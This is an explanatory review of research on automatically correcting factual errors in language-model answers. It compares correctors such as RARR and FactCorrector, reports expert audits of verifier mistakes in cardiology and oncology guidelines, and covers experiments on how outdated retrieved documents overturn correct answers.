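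Gao and colleagues measured such damage by having PaLM extract a short answer from each edited text. On Natural Questions, RARR's edits raised the accuracy of these answers by roughly 5%. On StrategyQA, all three editors lowered accuracy, by up to 2.6%. They suspect that misleading search results contributed to the drop, along with conclusions that no longer followed after the edits.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested correcting a wrong fact in a model's answer and having the model rewrite everything after it. They put 200 SimpleQA questions to three models and collected 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the right one and let the model continue. Excluding refusals, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

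Sadi and colleagues also tried inserting a different wrong fact, and the results weaken the apparent evidence that a true premise leads to true elaboration. Of the 97 answers that the models continued in both conditions, 45.4% had a later error after the right fact and 39.2% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The models mostly didn't know the truth, since they answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked again from scratch.

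The improvement may be partly due to how the answers were chosen. All of them had elaborated on a mistake, so almost any fresh continuation would tend to look better. A single small model, ALLaM-2-7B, also produced 72 of the 111 answers. Whatever caused the improvement, nearly half of the continuations still had an error after the correct fact was inserted, so a system that rewrites the rest of a text has to check the new part too.

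### FactCorrector on VELI5

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector on 200 answers from their own collection, VELI5. They compared it with RAC, CRITIC and two simple prompts, one to correct the answer from memory and one to rely only on the search results for the original question. The table shows factual precision, and each column is labeled with the model that both corrected and scored the answers.

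| Corrector | Mixtral | Llama 3.3 | Granite 4.0 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| FactCorrector | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| RAC | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| *CRITIC* | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| From memory | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| From one search | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

FactCorrector raised precision by 0.21 on average, and RAC raised it by 0.16. Correcting from memory raised it by 0.17, so most of the improvement on this test didn't require a knowledge base. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar Reddit discussions in training, which is plausible because the questions come from a public forum.

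Retrieved evidence made more difference on a set of 183 short biographies written by ChatGPT. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report these results as relative gain, which is the change in precision divided by the average of the old and new values. Doubling precision gives a relative gain of 0.67. With GPT-OSS, correction from memory lowered precision (−0.28), while FactCorrector gained 0.40, the single search 0.48 and RAC 0.51. FactCorrector had the best precision with two of the four models on the biographies, as many as on VELI5.

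### True claims that correctors rewrite

A corrector that works well on drafts full of errors may do harm when there is little to fix. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran the same systems on 200 answers to questions from the Reddit forum *AskHistorians*, where precision before correction was typically above 0.89. They ran four rival correctors with four models each, and precision fell in 12 of the 16 combinations. The largest drop, a relative 0.49, came when GPT-OSS corrected from memory. FactCorrector gained between 0 and 0.04. The paper describes all the rivals as losing precision, but its results include exceptions such as RAC with GPT-OSS, which gained 0.12 where FactCorrector gained nothing.

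They also gave the correctors 100 single claims that needed no correction at all. The claims came from Wikidata, and each had one text that supported it and one that contradicted it. DeepSeek-3.2 then judged whether the "corrected" claim still meant the same as the original. This table shows how often it did:

| Corrector | Mixtral | Llama 3.3 | Granite 4.0 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | 87% | 60% | 78% | 66% |
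| RAC | 87% | 77% | 73% | 89% |
| *CRITIC* | 41% | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| From memory | 30% | 17% | 17% | 37% |
| From one search | 10% | 6% | 13% | 19% |

With these models, FactCorrector altered the meaning of between 13% and 40% of true claims. Some of these changes may not be errors, because a judge might also reject a version that only adds detail. The test was also harsh, since half of the evidence was deliberately misleading. Still, the two simple prompts changed most of the claims they were given, apparently because asking a model to correct a claim implies that the claim is wrong.

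*CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese professional writing, measures the same tendency by counting edits per 100 characters. Passages with factual errors need 0.33 edits on this measure. A model called CEC3-4B made 0.34 in passages with no errors, about as many as the faulty passages need. Giving models retrieved passages didn't solve the problem. An agent, which works through the task in several steps, over-corrected much less than either retrieval set-up in the comparison.

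Some over-correction happens because irrelevant evidence misleads the editor. RARR once changed a true statement that *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC because it found a page inviting viewers to watch the series on MeTV, which shows reruns. Verifier errors alone can also cause over-correction. In the audit of cardiology answers in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), 15 correct claims became errors after the verifier wrongly refuted them.

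In a small human study of FactCorrector in ordinary use, annotators compared 30 VELI5 answers with their corrections, claim by claim. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims and left 26.4% wrong or not properly corrected. It fully preserved only 60.9% of the right claims and lost 27.7%. The average answer contained 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones, so FactCorrector fixed roughly 1.6 errors and lost roughly 1.2 true claims per answer.

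Those losses barely show in the automatic scores. Precision doesn't count true claims that were removed. Recall at $K$ counts supported claims, but FactCorrector still raised it slightly on VELI5 with all four models, presumably because the new versions contained other true claims that replaced the missing ones. The scores therefore overstate how well the corrections serve a reader who wanted the original answer with its mistakes removed.

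### When the corrector also keeps score

FactCorrector's results have a circularity problem because the same assessor, FactReasoner, running on the same language model, both selects the claims to change and calculates the precision of the result. If FactReasoner relies on a page with a wrong date, FactCorrector replaces the right date with the wrong one, and FactReasoner scores the change as an improvement.

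FactCorrector keeps a new version only if the assessor's score rises, a check that RAC and *CRITIC* lack. FactCorrector can therefore hardly lose precision on this measure, which probably explains part of its steady results on the *AskHistorians* answers.

The first row of the VELI5 table indicates how uncertain the scores are. All four models assessed the same 200 uncorrected answers, and their precision estimates ranged from 0.62 to 0.78. That gap of 0.16 comes purely from the choice of assessor and is as large as the average improvement from RAC.

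FactCorrector generated VELI5's reference corrections, so an editor judged on how closely it matches them would score higher for repeating FactCorrector's mistakes than for avoiding them. The precision scores above don't use these corrections.

The human study is the best check on these results because people, not FactReasoner, judged the edits. But it covered only 30 answers, and results varied so much between them that the true share of fixed claims could be more than ten percentage points above or below 67.4%.

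### Competing editors with the same evidence

Comparisons between complete systems mix up searching and editing. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, avoided this by giving every editor the same document. They took correct answers to questions about financial reports and inserted errors, such as a wrong date or an invented sentence. They then compared two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini, with smaller models that they had trained on similar examples. Three different language models scored the results by checking each statement against the document:

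| Editor | Scored by GPT-4 Turbo | Scored by o3-mini | Scored by Llama Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Phi-4, trained on 36,000 examples | 91.4 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| o3 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.8 |

Even with the right document, GPT-4.1 mini corrected almost nothing in the financial test set. On a second test set, based on Wikipedia, the same model raised the score from about 34 to 67, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, so the difficulty lay in the financial material. Tan and colleagues attribute the failure to weak numerical reasoning.

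The best editor depends on which model does the scoring. Phi-4 has a tiny lead when GPT-4 Turbo scores the edits, and o3 leads by almost ten points when o3-mini does. The close relation between o3-mini and o3 may have affected that result, though Llama Scout also scores o3 higher. Phi-4 was also trained on the kinds of error in the test, an advantage it wouldn't have with mistakes that a model makes by itself.

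Finding errors and fixing them were also somewhat different skills. Phi-4 was better than o3 at deciding whether a financial passage contained an error, with an F1 of 97.5 against 90.3, but two of the three scorers rated o3's repairs higher. A developer could reasonably use a small trained model to flag passages and a stronger one to rewrite them.

The effect of correction also depends on the task. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compares several correction methods on Llama 3.1 70B. On HotpotQA, where the answers are in Wikipedia, RARR raised accuracy from 81.28 to 90.49 and CRITIC raised it to 85.57. Just prompting the model to reason step by step raised it to 86.13. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RARR lowered accuracy by 2.13 points, probably because a web page is unlikely to contain the answer to a made-up word problem, so search results are more likely to mislead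 the model than help it.

### Newer models shown their own errors

Several recent tests measure whether a model can use a correction it is given, without having to search for one. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, had four models answer clinical questions and explain their reasoning. A judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, split each explanation into claims and flagged those with errors. The model then received its flagged claims with the type of each error and, for medical exam questions, the reference text they had been checked against, and answered again.

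GPT-5.4-mini used this to reduce the share of its claims that contradicted medical references from 4.2% to 2.0%, and claims with no basis in those references fell by a third. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reduced three common types of error by 16% to 31%. Qwen3-32B reduced only the contradictions, by 19%. Llama-3.2-3B showed no measurable improvement on any type. It removed most of the internal contradictions it was shown but introduced new ones at about twice the rate of the other models.

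Like FactCorrector's results, these are circular because the judge that flagged the errors also scored the rewrites. Jang and colleagues did compare the judge with human annotators and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The rates are shares of claims, so a model could also lower them by dropping a flagged statement instead of fixing it. However, the test ran with reasoning switched off and included none of the largest current models, so it may well understate what the best models can do with the same feedback.

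Broken links offer a cleaner test because a program can check them without judging meaning. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave three models a tool that tries to open each cited web address. If the page is missing, the tool looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. This helps distinguish pages that have disappeared from those that probably never existed. The models answered 435 questions written by experts and could check and replace their links any number of times.

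| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The drop is large, but its exact size is a little uncertain. Rao and colleagues also report that 1.8% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers were probably invented, which doesn't fit with a total of 0.6% broken.

The weaker GPT-5-nano had the same tool, but 7.5% of its links were still broken at the end. It called the checker and then proposed the same bad addresses again, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. Like Llama-3.2-3B in the clinical test, it couldn't act on accurate feedback.

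For the three stronger models, 10% to 20% of links remained unclassified, mostly because websites block automated visitors or charge for access. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 89% were working or merely blocked. The tool doesn't read the pages, so a link that passes may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

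## Expert audits of correction, claim by claim

Most tests of correction treat the verifier's verdicts as correct, so a system can get credit for changing a claim that was already true. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing the claims with the source by hand, which is slow and often takes expert knowledge.

Automatic labels can also produce results that make no sense. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli used such labels to measure how often eight legal RAG systems make unsupported claims. Their main rate counts an answer if the evidence contradicts any of its claims or neither supports nor contradicts one. A stricter rate counts only contradictions, so it should never be higher than the main rate. Yet for GPT-5 with BM25 search, on questions about a national civil code, the stricter rate is 16.6% and the main rate is 8.3%,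 so the labels or the calculation must be inconsistent. Das and colleagues recommend that future work use labels reviewed by experts. According to *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), a legal expert checked 968 claims for the underlying benchmark and judged 86.6% correct, but this check didn't measure how often the automatic verdicts are right.

### 606 refutations checked by hand

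For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026), Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid checked every claim that a verifier had refuted on its first pass. They used 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. 100 of the questions describe a patient and ask how the guideline applies, and the other 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. The knowledge base has 627 records of guideline text, tables and figures. They compared the tables and figures with the original documents by hand, so a claim that contradicts a record should also contradict the guideline.

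The system works in five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from its weights in six or seven sentences, with no hedging.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, splits the answer into atomic claims.
3. The system retrieves five passages for each claim about the guidelines.
4. GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the system checks the new answer, for up to three rounds.

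Masimov and colleagues tried four retrieval set-ups. One kept each table whole, and another split tables into single recommendations or rows. The other two also used split tables, but one searched only the right guideline and the other searched only the right section of it. Each set-up ran three times on each of 160 questions, which gave 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four set-ups checked the same draft.

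GPT-4.1-mini refuted 606 claims in the drafts. This is what the audit found:

| Finding | Refuted claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real error that contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
| Verifier mistake, because the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 38.8% |
| Correct according to another source, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
| Follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

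The verifier's overall precision, the share of its refutations that were real errors, was therefore below one half, ranging from 44.7% to 50.6% across the four set-ups. The best set-up searched only the right section, which requires knowing the section in advance. The last row of the table could arguably count as real errors, since a doctor would want a claim from an old guideline corrected. Including it raises overall precision to 53%.

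Many of the 606 refutations concern the same claim in different runs or set-ups. They cover 160 distinct claims, of which 59 are real errors. Of these errors, 25 involve a wrong number, such as a threshold or dose. Another 14 misstate the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cite part of a guideline for something it doesn't contain.

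### What the verifier missed

Baghirli, a practising internist, also reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing any model's verdict. The claims came from a sample of 300 that GPT-5.4 had already judged a second time. Baghirli reviewed all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed and found three wrong, then reviewed 89 of the remaining 289 and found two wrong. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the share of accepted claims that are wrong:

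$$\frac{289}{300}\cdot\frac{2}{89} + \frac{11}{300}\cdot\frac{3}{11} \approx 3.2\%$$

The 95% interval for the error rate among accepted claims runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so it missed about 450 errors, with a range of 95 to 963. Based on the central estimate, it caught 284 of about 736 errors, or 39%.

These figures also explain why its precision was so low. Let $e$ be the share of claims that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong claims that the verifier refutes, and $f$ the share of the other claims that it refutes anyway. Then

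$$\text{precision} = \frac{e\,r}{e\,r + (1-e)\,f}$$

In the cardiology drafts, $e$ is about 0.05, $r$ about 0.39 and $f$ about 0.023, which gives a precision of 0.47. The verifier refuted only about one in 43 of the claims that had no real error, but such claims were so common that they made up more than half of its refutations. With the same verifier, better drafts would lower precision, to about 0.30 if GPT-5.4 made half as many errors.

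Audits in other fields have also found that verifiers are less reliable when they reject a claim. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims from biographies and other long answers without seeing the labels from VeriScore, an automatic checker that uses web search. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, partly because it gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support.

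Telling a contradiction from a lack of evidence is hard in general. For *LLMpedia* (2026), experts reviewed 99 verdicts on claims checked against Wikipedia. The model judge had marked 33 of the claims as refuted, and the experts marked 24. They disagreed most often about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just failed to mention it. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese medical dataset, shows a similar weakness in GPT-4o, which had an F1 of 82.6 on supported claims and 45.5 on refuted ones, compared with 95.8 and 84.2 for people.

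Verifiers do much better on short, clear-cut claims than on full answers. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) found that GPT-4o agreed with three pharmacists on all 20 statements in a set about medicines, half of them false. They also tested it on a full answer written for an imagined patient who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus. One part of the answer advised stopping the drug after a positive pregnancy test, and another advised stopping at once. GPT-4o accepted all 13 claims it identified in the answer, and a separate check for contradictions also missed the conflict. Ryan and colleagues note that a clinician could have corrected such errors, but a patient could have been misled.

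### How a wrong refutation breaks a true sentence

Suppose a draft correctly states that a guideline recommends an operation for patients with symptoms. The search returns a passage about patients without symptoms, for whom the operation is only an option to consider. The verifier does not account for the difference and marks the claim as refuted. GPT-5.4 then receives the claim, the verifier's reason, and an instruction to fix this problem and keep everything else. If it follows the instruction, it replaces a true sentence with a false one.

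GPT-5.4 doesn't always comply. It may keep the claim, or weaken it until the verifier stops objecting. Masimov and colleagues traced what happened to each distinct claim:

| Outcome | Real errors (59) | Verifier mistakes (75) |
|---|---|---|
| The final claim was correct | 38 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 weakened the claim to something easier to defend | 8 | 17 |
| The claim became wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
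| GPT-5.4 kept the claim | 1 | 12 |
| The verifier still refuted it after three rounds | 6 | 8 |
| The outcome varied between runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

Correction worked for most of the real errors, but it made one in five of the wrongly refuted claims false. Weakening a claim is safer, though it can leave a doctor with vaguer advice than the guideline gives.

The process stops when the verifier no longer refutes any claims, which happened in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the set-up. In the remaining final answers, the verifier still refuted 76 claims, but 27 of them were correct. Of the 49 errors, 26 were original mistakes that the system had failed to fix, 17 were introduced by correction, 3 came from a different guideline version, and 3 were new errors of other kinds.

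### Whether errors fell tenfold

Masimov and colleagues conclude that their system reduced errors by "roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 to 32. But 284 is a number of claims and 32 is a number of final answers, some of which contain several errors. Comparing claims with claims gives a smaller improvement, and including the estimate of unflagged errors makes it smaller still:

| What is compared | Before | After | Reduction |
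|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors with final answers that contain one | 284 | 32 | 8.9 times |
| Flagged errors with errors still flagged at the end | 284 | 49 | 5.8 times |
| All errors, including the estimated unflagged ones | about 736 | about 501 | 1.5 times |

On this estimate, the system removed about a third of all errors. If the number of unflagged errors is at the low end of its interval, total errors fell by a factor of 2.6, and if it is at the high end, they fell by a factor of 1.2. The calculation assumes that the rewriting step did not change the accepted claims, as instructed in the prompt.

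The figure of 49 is probably too low, because it includes only errors that the verifier still refuted at the end. It leaves out true claims that correction made false and the verifier then accepted. Elsewhere in the paper, Masimov and colleagues count 44 cases in which correction did harm, compared with the 17 here. If the other 27 also stayed in the final answers, flagged errors fell less than fourfold.

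The headline claim that only 1.7% of final answers contain a genuine error has the same weakness, because it leaves out the roughly 450 unflagged errors, about one for every four answers.

The errors Baghirli found among the accepted claims were all slight misstatements of the guideline, not inventions. Two gave 175 beats per minute as the threshold for a fast heart rhythm, where the guideline gives 170. Another stated that the guideline firmly recommends a treatment that it only tells doctors to consider. Still, a doctor who uses such a system is probably looking for exactly these details.

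The system therefore repairs the errors it catches fairly well, but it probably misses more errors than it catches. Improving the rewriting alone would do little to reduce the number it misses.

### The oncology study

The cardiology system follows a design that Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested on cancer guidelines. In their version, GPT-4o writes the draft with retrieved passages already in front of it. It then labels each atomic claim true or false with the help of seven newly retrieved passages, and rewrites the false ones. Medical reviewers judged the verdicts and compared the answers before and after correction:

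| Question set | Questions | Precision | Recall | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | 50 | 66% | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 100% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a tumour board | 40 | 85% | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 86% | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

Recall, the share of wrong claims that the verifier caught, was about half outside the tuning set, so this system also missed many errors. Precision was much higher than in the cardiology study, but the reason isn't clear because the models, prompts, questions and reviewers all differed. The perfect precision on the second set is less impressive because the verifier found something to correct in only seven of the 60 answers.

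The abstract reports that "up to" 50% of answers were improved and 80% of hallucinations were detected. The 50% figure comes only from the tumour board, where doctors from several specialties discuss difficult cases. The 80% figure comes only from MedGemma 27B, a medical model, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected between 0% and 50% of hallucinations, depending on the question set. Hallucinations made up no more than 2% of its claims, so these percentages are based on only a few cases.

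Vladika and colleagues accepted more false alarms in order to catch more errors. During tuning, adding four worked examples to the prompts raised recall from 44% to 78% and lowered precision from 95% to 61%. They considered this worthwhile because the rewriting step could dismiss a false alarm. GPT-4o often did so, but on the tumour board cases it still rewrote 17% of wrongly flagged claims into false ones. On the tuning questions, MedGemma did this to 44% of wrongly flagged claims and Llama 3 70B to 50%. A developer who wants high recall therefore has to test how the rewriting model handles wrongly flagged claims.

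Correction helped most on the tumour board cases, where the drafts had more to fix. On the easier neurology questions, it improved about five answers and made two worse.

### Repeated runs and second verifiers

Running the cardiology system again often found different errors. In a single run, each set-up caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 confirmed errors, while three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. More than half of the errors a set-up caught were found in only one of its three runs.

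These percentages overestimate recall because the 59 errors include only those the system flagged at least once. But each run apparently started from a new draft, so an error "missed" in one run may not have been in that draft. The results don't show how much a developer would gain by checking one fixed draft three times.

More runs are cheap, at under two cents per answer, but they also add false alarms. Of the 160 distinct claims flagged in any run by any set-up, only 37% were real errors. Agreement between set-ups helps identify real errors, since 56% of the claims flagged by all four were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged by only one.

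Vladika and colleagues tried a different kind of repetition, in which the same model judged each claim several times and the system combined the verdicts. This brought no significant gain and lowered recall. If a verifier flags an error only occasionally, a majority vote will usually miss the error, whereas acting on every flag will catch it.

A second verifier can screen refutations before anything is rewritten. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rejudge the 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted, along with a sample of 300 it had accepted. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the 906 claims, which gives a kappa of 0.505, usually called moderate agreement. GPT-5.4 declined to refute 223 of the refuted claims, but refuted only 11 of the accepted ones.

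If the system rewrote a claim only when both models refuted it, 383 of the 606 refutations would remain and precision would rise from 47% to 61%, but 50 of the 284 real errors would go uncorrected. The rule would also prevent some harmful corrections, since GPT-5.4 would not have refuted the original claim in 20 of the 44 harmful cases. This seems worthwhile for medical text, provided that a person reviews the claims on which the models disagree. That review should include disputed acceptances, because three of the 11 were wrong, compared with two of the 89 undisputed claims that Baghirli reviewed.

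Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4 would not clearly raise precision. GPT-5.4 agreed with nearly half of the smaller model's mistakes (113 of 235). It also made new ones, since eight of the 11 accepted claims it disputed were correct. Scaled to all 14,274 accepted claims, this would mean about 380 new false alarms, though the projection rests on only those 11 disputed claims.

A larger panel may work better when the evidence is short and already provided. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, had five models from different developers check facts in summaries of cancer research against the original abstracts. When at least four of the five had to accept a fact, the panel's agreement with human experts reached a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.43 among the experts themselves. The models didn't have to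 search for evidence, so a badly chosen passage couldn't mislead them, as it can mislead a guideline verifier. Several of the researchers work for Pfizer, which sells cancer drugs.

### How far to trust the auditors

A single clinician, Baghirli, who is also a co-author, confirmed all the real errors in the cardiology study. She or he checked the 62 distinct claims provisionally labelled as real errors and moved three to another category. The paper describes no similar clinical check of the claims labelled as verifier mistakes, which account for 235 instances. Both models had refuted 113 of these instances, and Masimov and colleagues want to examine those 113 again. If all 113 were real errors, the verifier's precision would be 66%.

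Experts often disagree about refutations, the verdicts that matter most in correction. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians checked each of 13,290 statements about hospital patients against the patients' records. On atomic claims from text written by a model, pairs of clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time. On claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", they agreed only 34% of the time. When one clinician out of three dissents, one pair in three still agrees, so the clinicians probably weren't unanimous on most of these claims.

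Experts can also miss errors when they work without help. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in long research reports from their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right at first, and 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing a model's verdicts and reasons. Those reports are harder to check than a guideline threshold, but Baghirli's blind review may also have missed some errors among the accepted claims. If so, the true error rate is above 3.2%.

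The cardiology results also cover only one field, and it is a demanding one because ESC guidelines are full of thresholds and finely graded recommendations. The verifier was a small model that is now well behind the best available, and every model in the checking system came from OpenAI. The exact percentages may not hold for newer verifiers or other subjects. But whatever the verifier or subject, when nearly all the claims in a draft are true, the verifier has to be right about almost all of them before most of its refutations are correct.

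## Experiments with out-of-date knowledge bases

A correction system can introduce errors even when every page it searches was once correct. If a draft gives the current recommendation and the knowledge base still has the old one, the verifier refutes a true claim and the editor replaces it with an outdated one. The cardiology audit found a few mismatches between guideline versions, but most experiments on stale documents involve RAG systems or the memories of AI agents. These experiments are still relevant to correction because an editor faces the same choice between a model's statement and a passage that contradicts it.

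### How a source goes stale

Documents go out of date when facts change, and the old pages remain available. Publishers leave earlier versions online, other sites copy them, and companies keep old manuals for customers with old products. A search then has to choose between versions with almost the same wording. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the time limit matches both versions almost equally well because nothing in the question favours either number.

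*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval with questions about facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. The top five results of a BM25 search included a page with the current answer for 87% of questions and a page with an outdated answer for 88%.

Sorting documents by publication date doesn't reliably filter out outdated ones, because the date doesn't show whether a document still applies. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) points out that a document from 2018 may state a fact that stays true until 2022, while one from 2023 may describe events of 2020. Sometimes the right document is an old one. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), programmers ask how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of the software Node.js, and the search also returns pages for versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2. The newest page marks the function as deprecated,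 which is the wrong answer for version 15.14.0.

Amendments make this harder because they may replace only part of a document. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a construction project in which someone asks what grade of concrete to use for a station box. The answer is Grade 40, although retaining walls that aren't attached to the box may stay at Grade 30. Finding this answer requires tracing deletions and replacements through documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024. An ordinary search returns passages from all three without showing which rules are still in force.

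### Right answers overturned by old documents

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a right answer. It collects 317 reversals, cases in which an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades.

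Each model first answered the questions without retrieval. Ahmed and colleagues kept only the questions it got right, gave it one outdated document for each, and counted how many answers were no longer right. The document was a single line with a year and the old recommendation. In some versions the line had the label "most current", and in some the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. These are the shares of right medical answers that two small open models lost:

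| Presentation of the outdated document | Llama 3.1 8B (53 answers) | Qwen2.5 7B (51 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" label, no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral label, instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" label, instruction to follow it | 66% | 76% |

The paper's abstract gives the 30% and 37% figures without specifying that they cover only medicine. In the other three fields, neutral presentation overturned 15% to 17% of Llama's right answers and 29% to 44% of Qwen's.

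With the "most current" label and the instruction, four open models lost between 17% and 91% of their right answers. Both extremes came from Llama 3.1 70B, which lost 7 of 42 right answers about software and 58 of 64 about medicine. The much newer GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly without retrieval, but in a stress test it lost 74 of 83 right medical answers. It lost a much smaller share in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though these samples are small.

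Ahmed and colleagues also gave six open models the current version of each medical document, with the same instruction to follow it. The models then correctly answered 97% to 100% of the questions they had previously got wrong, and no right answer became wrong. So the models could use documents well, but they followed outdated ones too.

The results with the instruction are weak evidence of a fault in the models, because a model that followed the old document was following the prompt. The neutral condition is a better guide to ordinary use, but the study didn't test it with current documents and so can't show how often the models would have accepted a good correction without the instruction.

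A model can mark a document's advice as uncertain and still follow it. In separate prompts, Ahmed and colleagues asked two models whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5 7B marked 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations as uncertain. On 49 questions where it had given that verdict and already had the right answer, it still got 36 wrong when told to follow the document. Llama 3.1 8B marked all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones, so its warnings were unreliable.

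The study's main limits are its documents and models. Its one-line documents omit the text that surrounds a recommendation in a real guideline, including any notice of withdrawal, and the models received no other passage that could contradict them. Most of the detailed results come from open models released in 2024. The automatic judge that labelled the answers agreed with people on 92.5% of a sample of 200, but on only 84% of those about platform policy.

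### Changing only the date of the question

Current and outdated documents differ in content as well as age, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of age. Ahmed and colleagues isolated it with 50 reversals for which an official source shows when the old recommendation stopped applying. If guidance from 2012 applied until 2020, for example, they gave the model that guidance with a question set in 2018 and again with the same question set in 2023. Everything else stayed the same, and the model chose between the old answer and the new one.

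The score is the share of old answers while the guidance was valid minus the share after it lapsed. A model that always follows or always ignores the document scores 0, and one that switches every time scores 1.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
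| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models switched correctly on only 6 and 7 of the 50 items. When it also stated when the guidance stopped applying, they switched almost every time, but the small models still often failed.

The low scores in the first column don't necessarily reflect poor reasoning about time. A document's date and today's date don't show whether anyone has since withdrawn the guidance, so that information has to come from the model's weights. Once the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Tests of the models' internals fit this explanation. When Ahmed and colleagues copied the large models' internal state for the question's date from one prompt into the other, most of the preference for the old or new answer moved with it. The components involved also helped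 with ordinary date comparisons and with deciding whether a number exceeded a threshold.

### How many stale documents are too many

The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from any study. Suppose that a system retrieves one document per question, that a current document gives 98% accuracy, and that a stale one overturns 35% of right answers and never repairs a wrong one. If $a$ is the model's accuracy without retrieval and $s$ is the share of retrieved documents that are stale, accuracy with retrieval is

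$$0.98\,(1-s) + 0.65\,a\,s$$

Retrieval helps as long as this is greater than $a$, which means

$$s < \frac{0.98 - a}{0.98 - 0.65\,a}$$

The limit is 0.11/0.4145, or about 27%, for a model that is right 87% of the time unaided, and about 63% for one that is right 61% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues measured these accuracies for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, respectively, on recent medical reversals. The 35% loss of right answers used here is close to the two small models' rates under neutral presentation. If the model is prompted to follow its documents and loses 75% of its right answers, the limits fall to about 14% and 45%.

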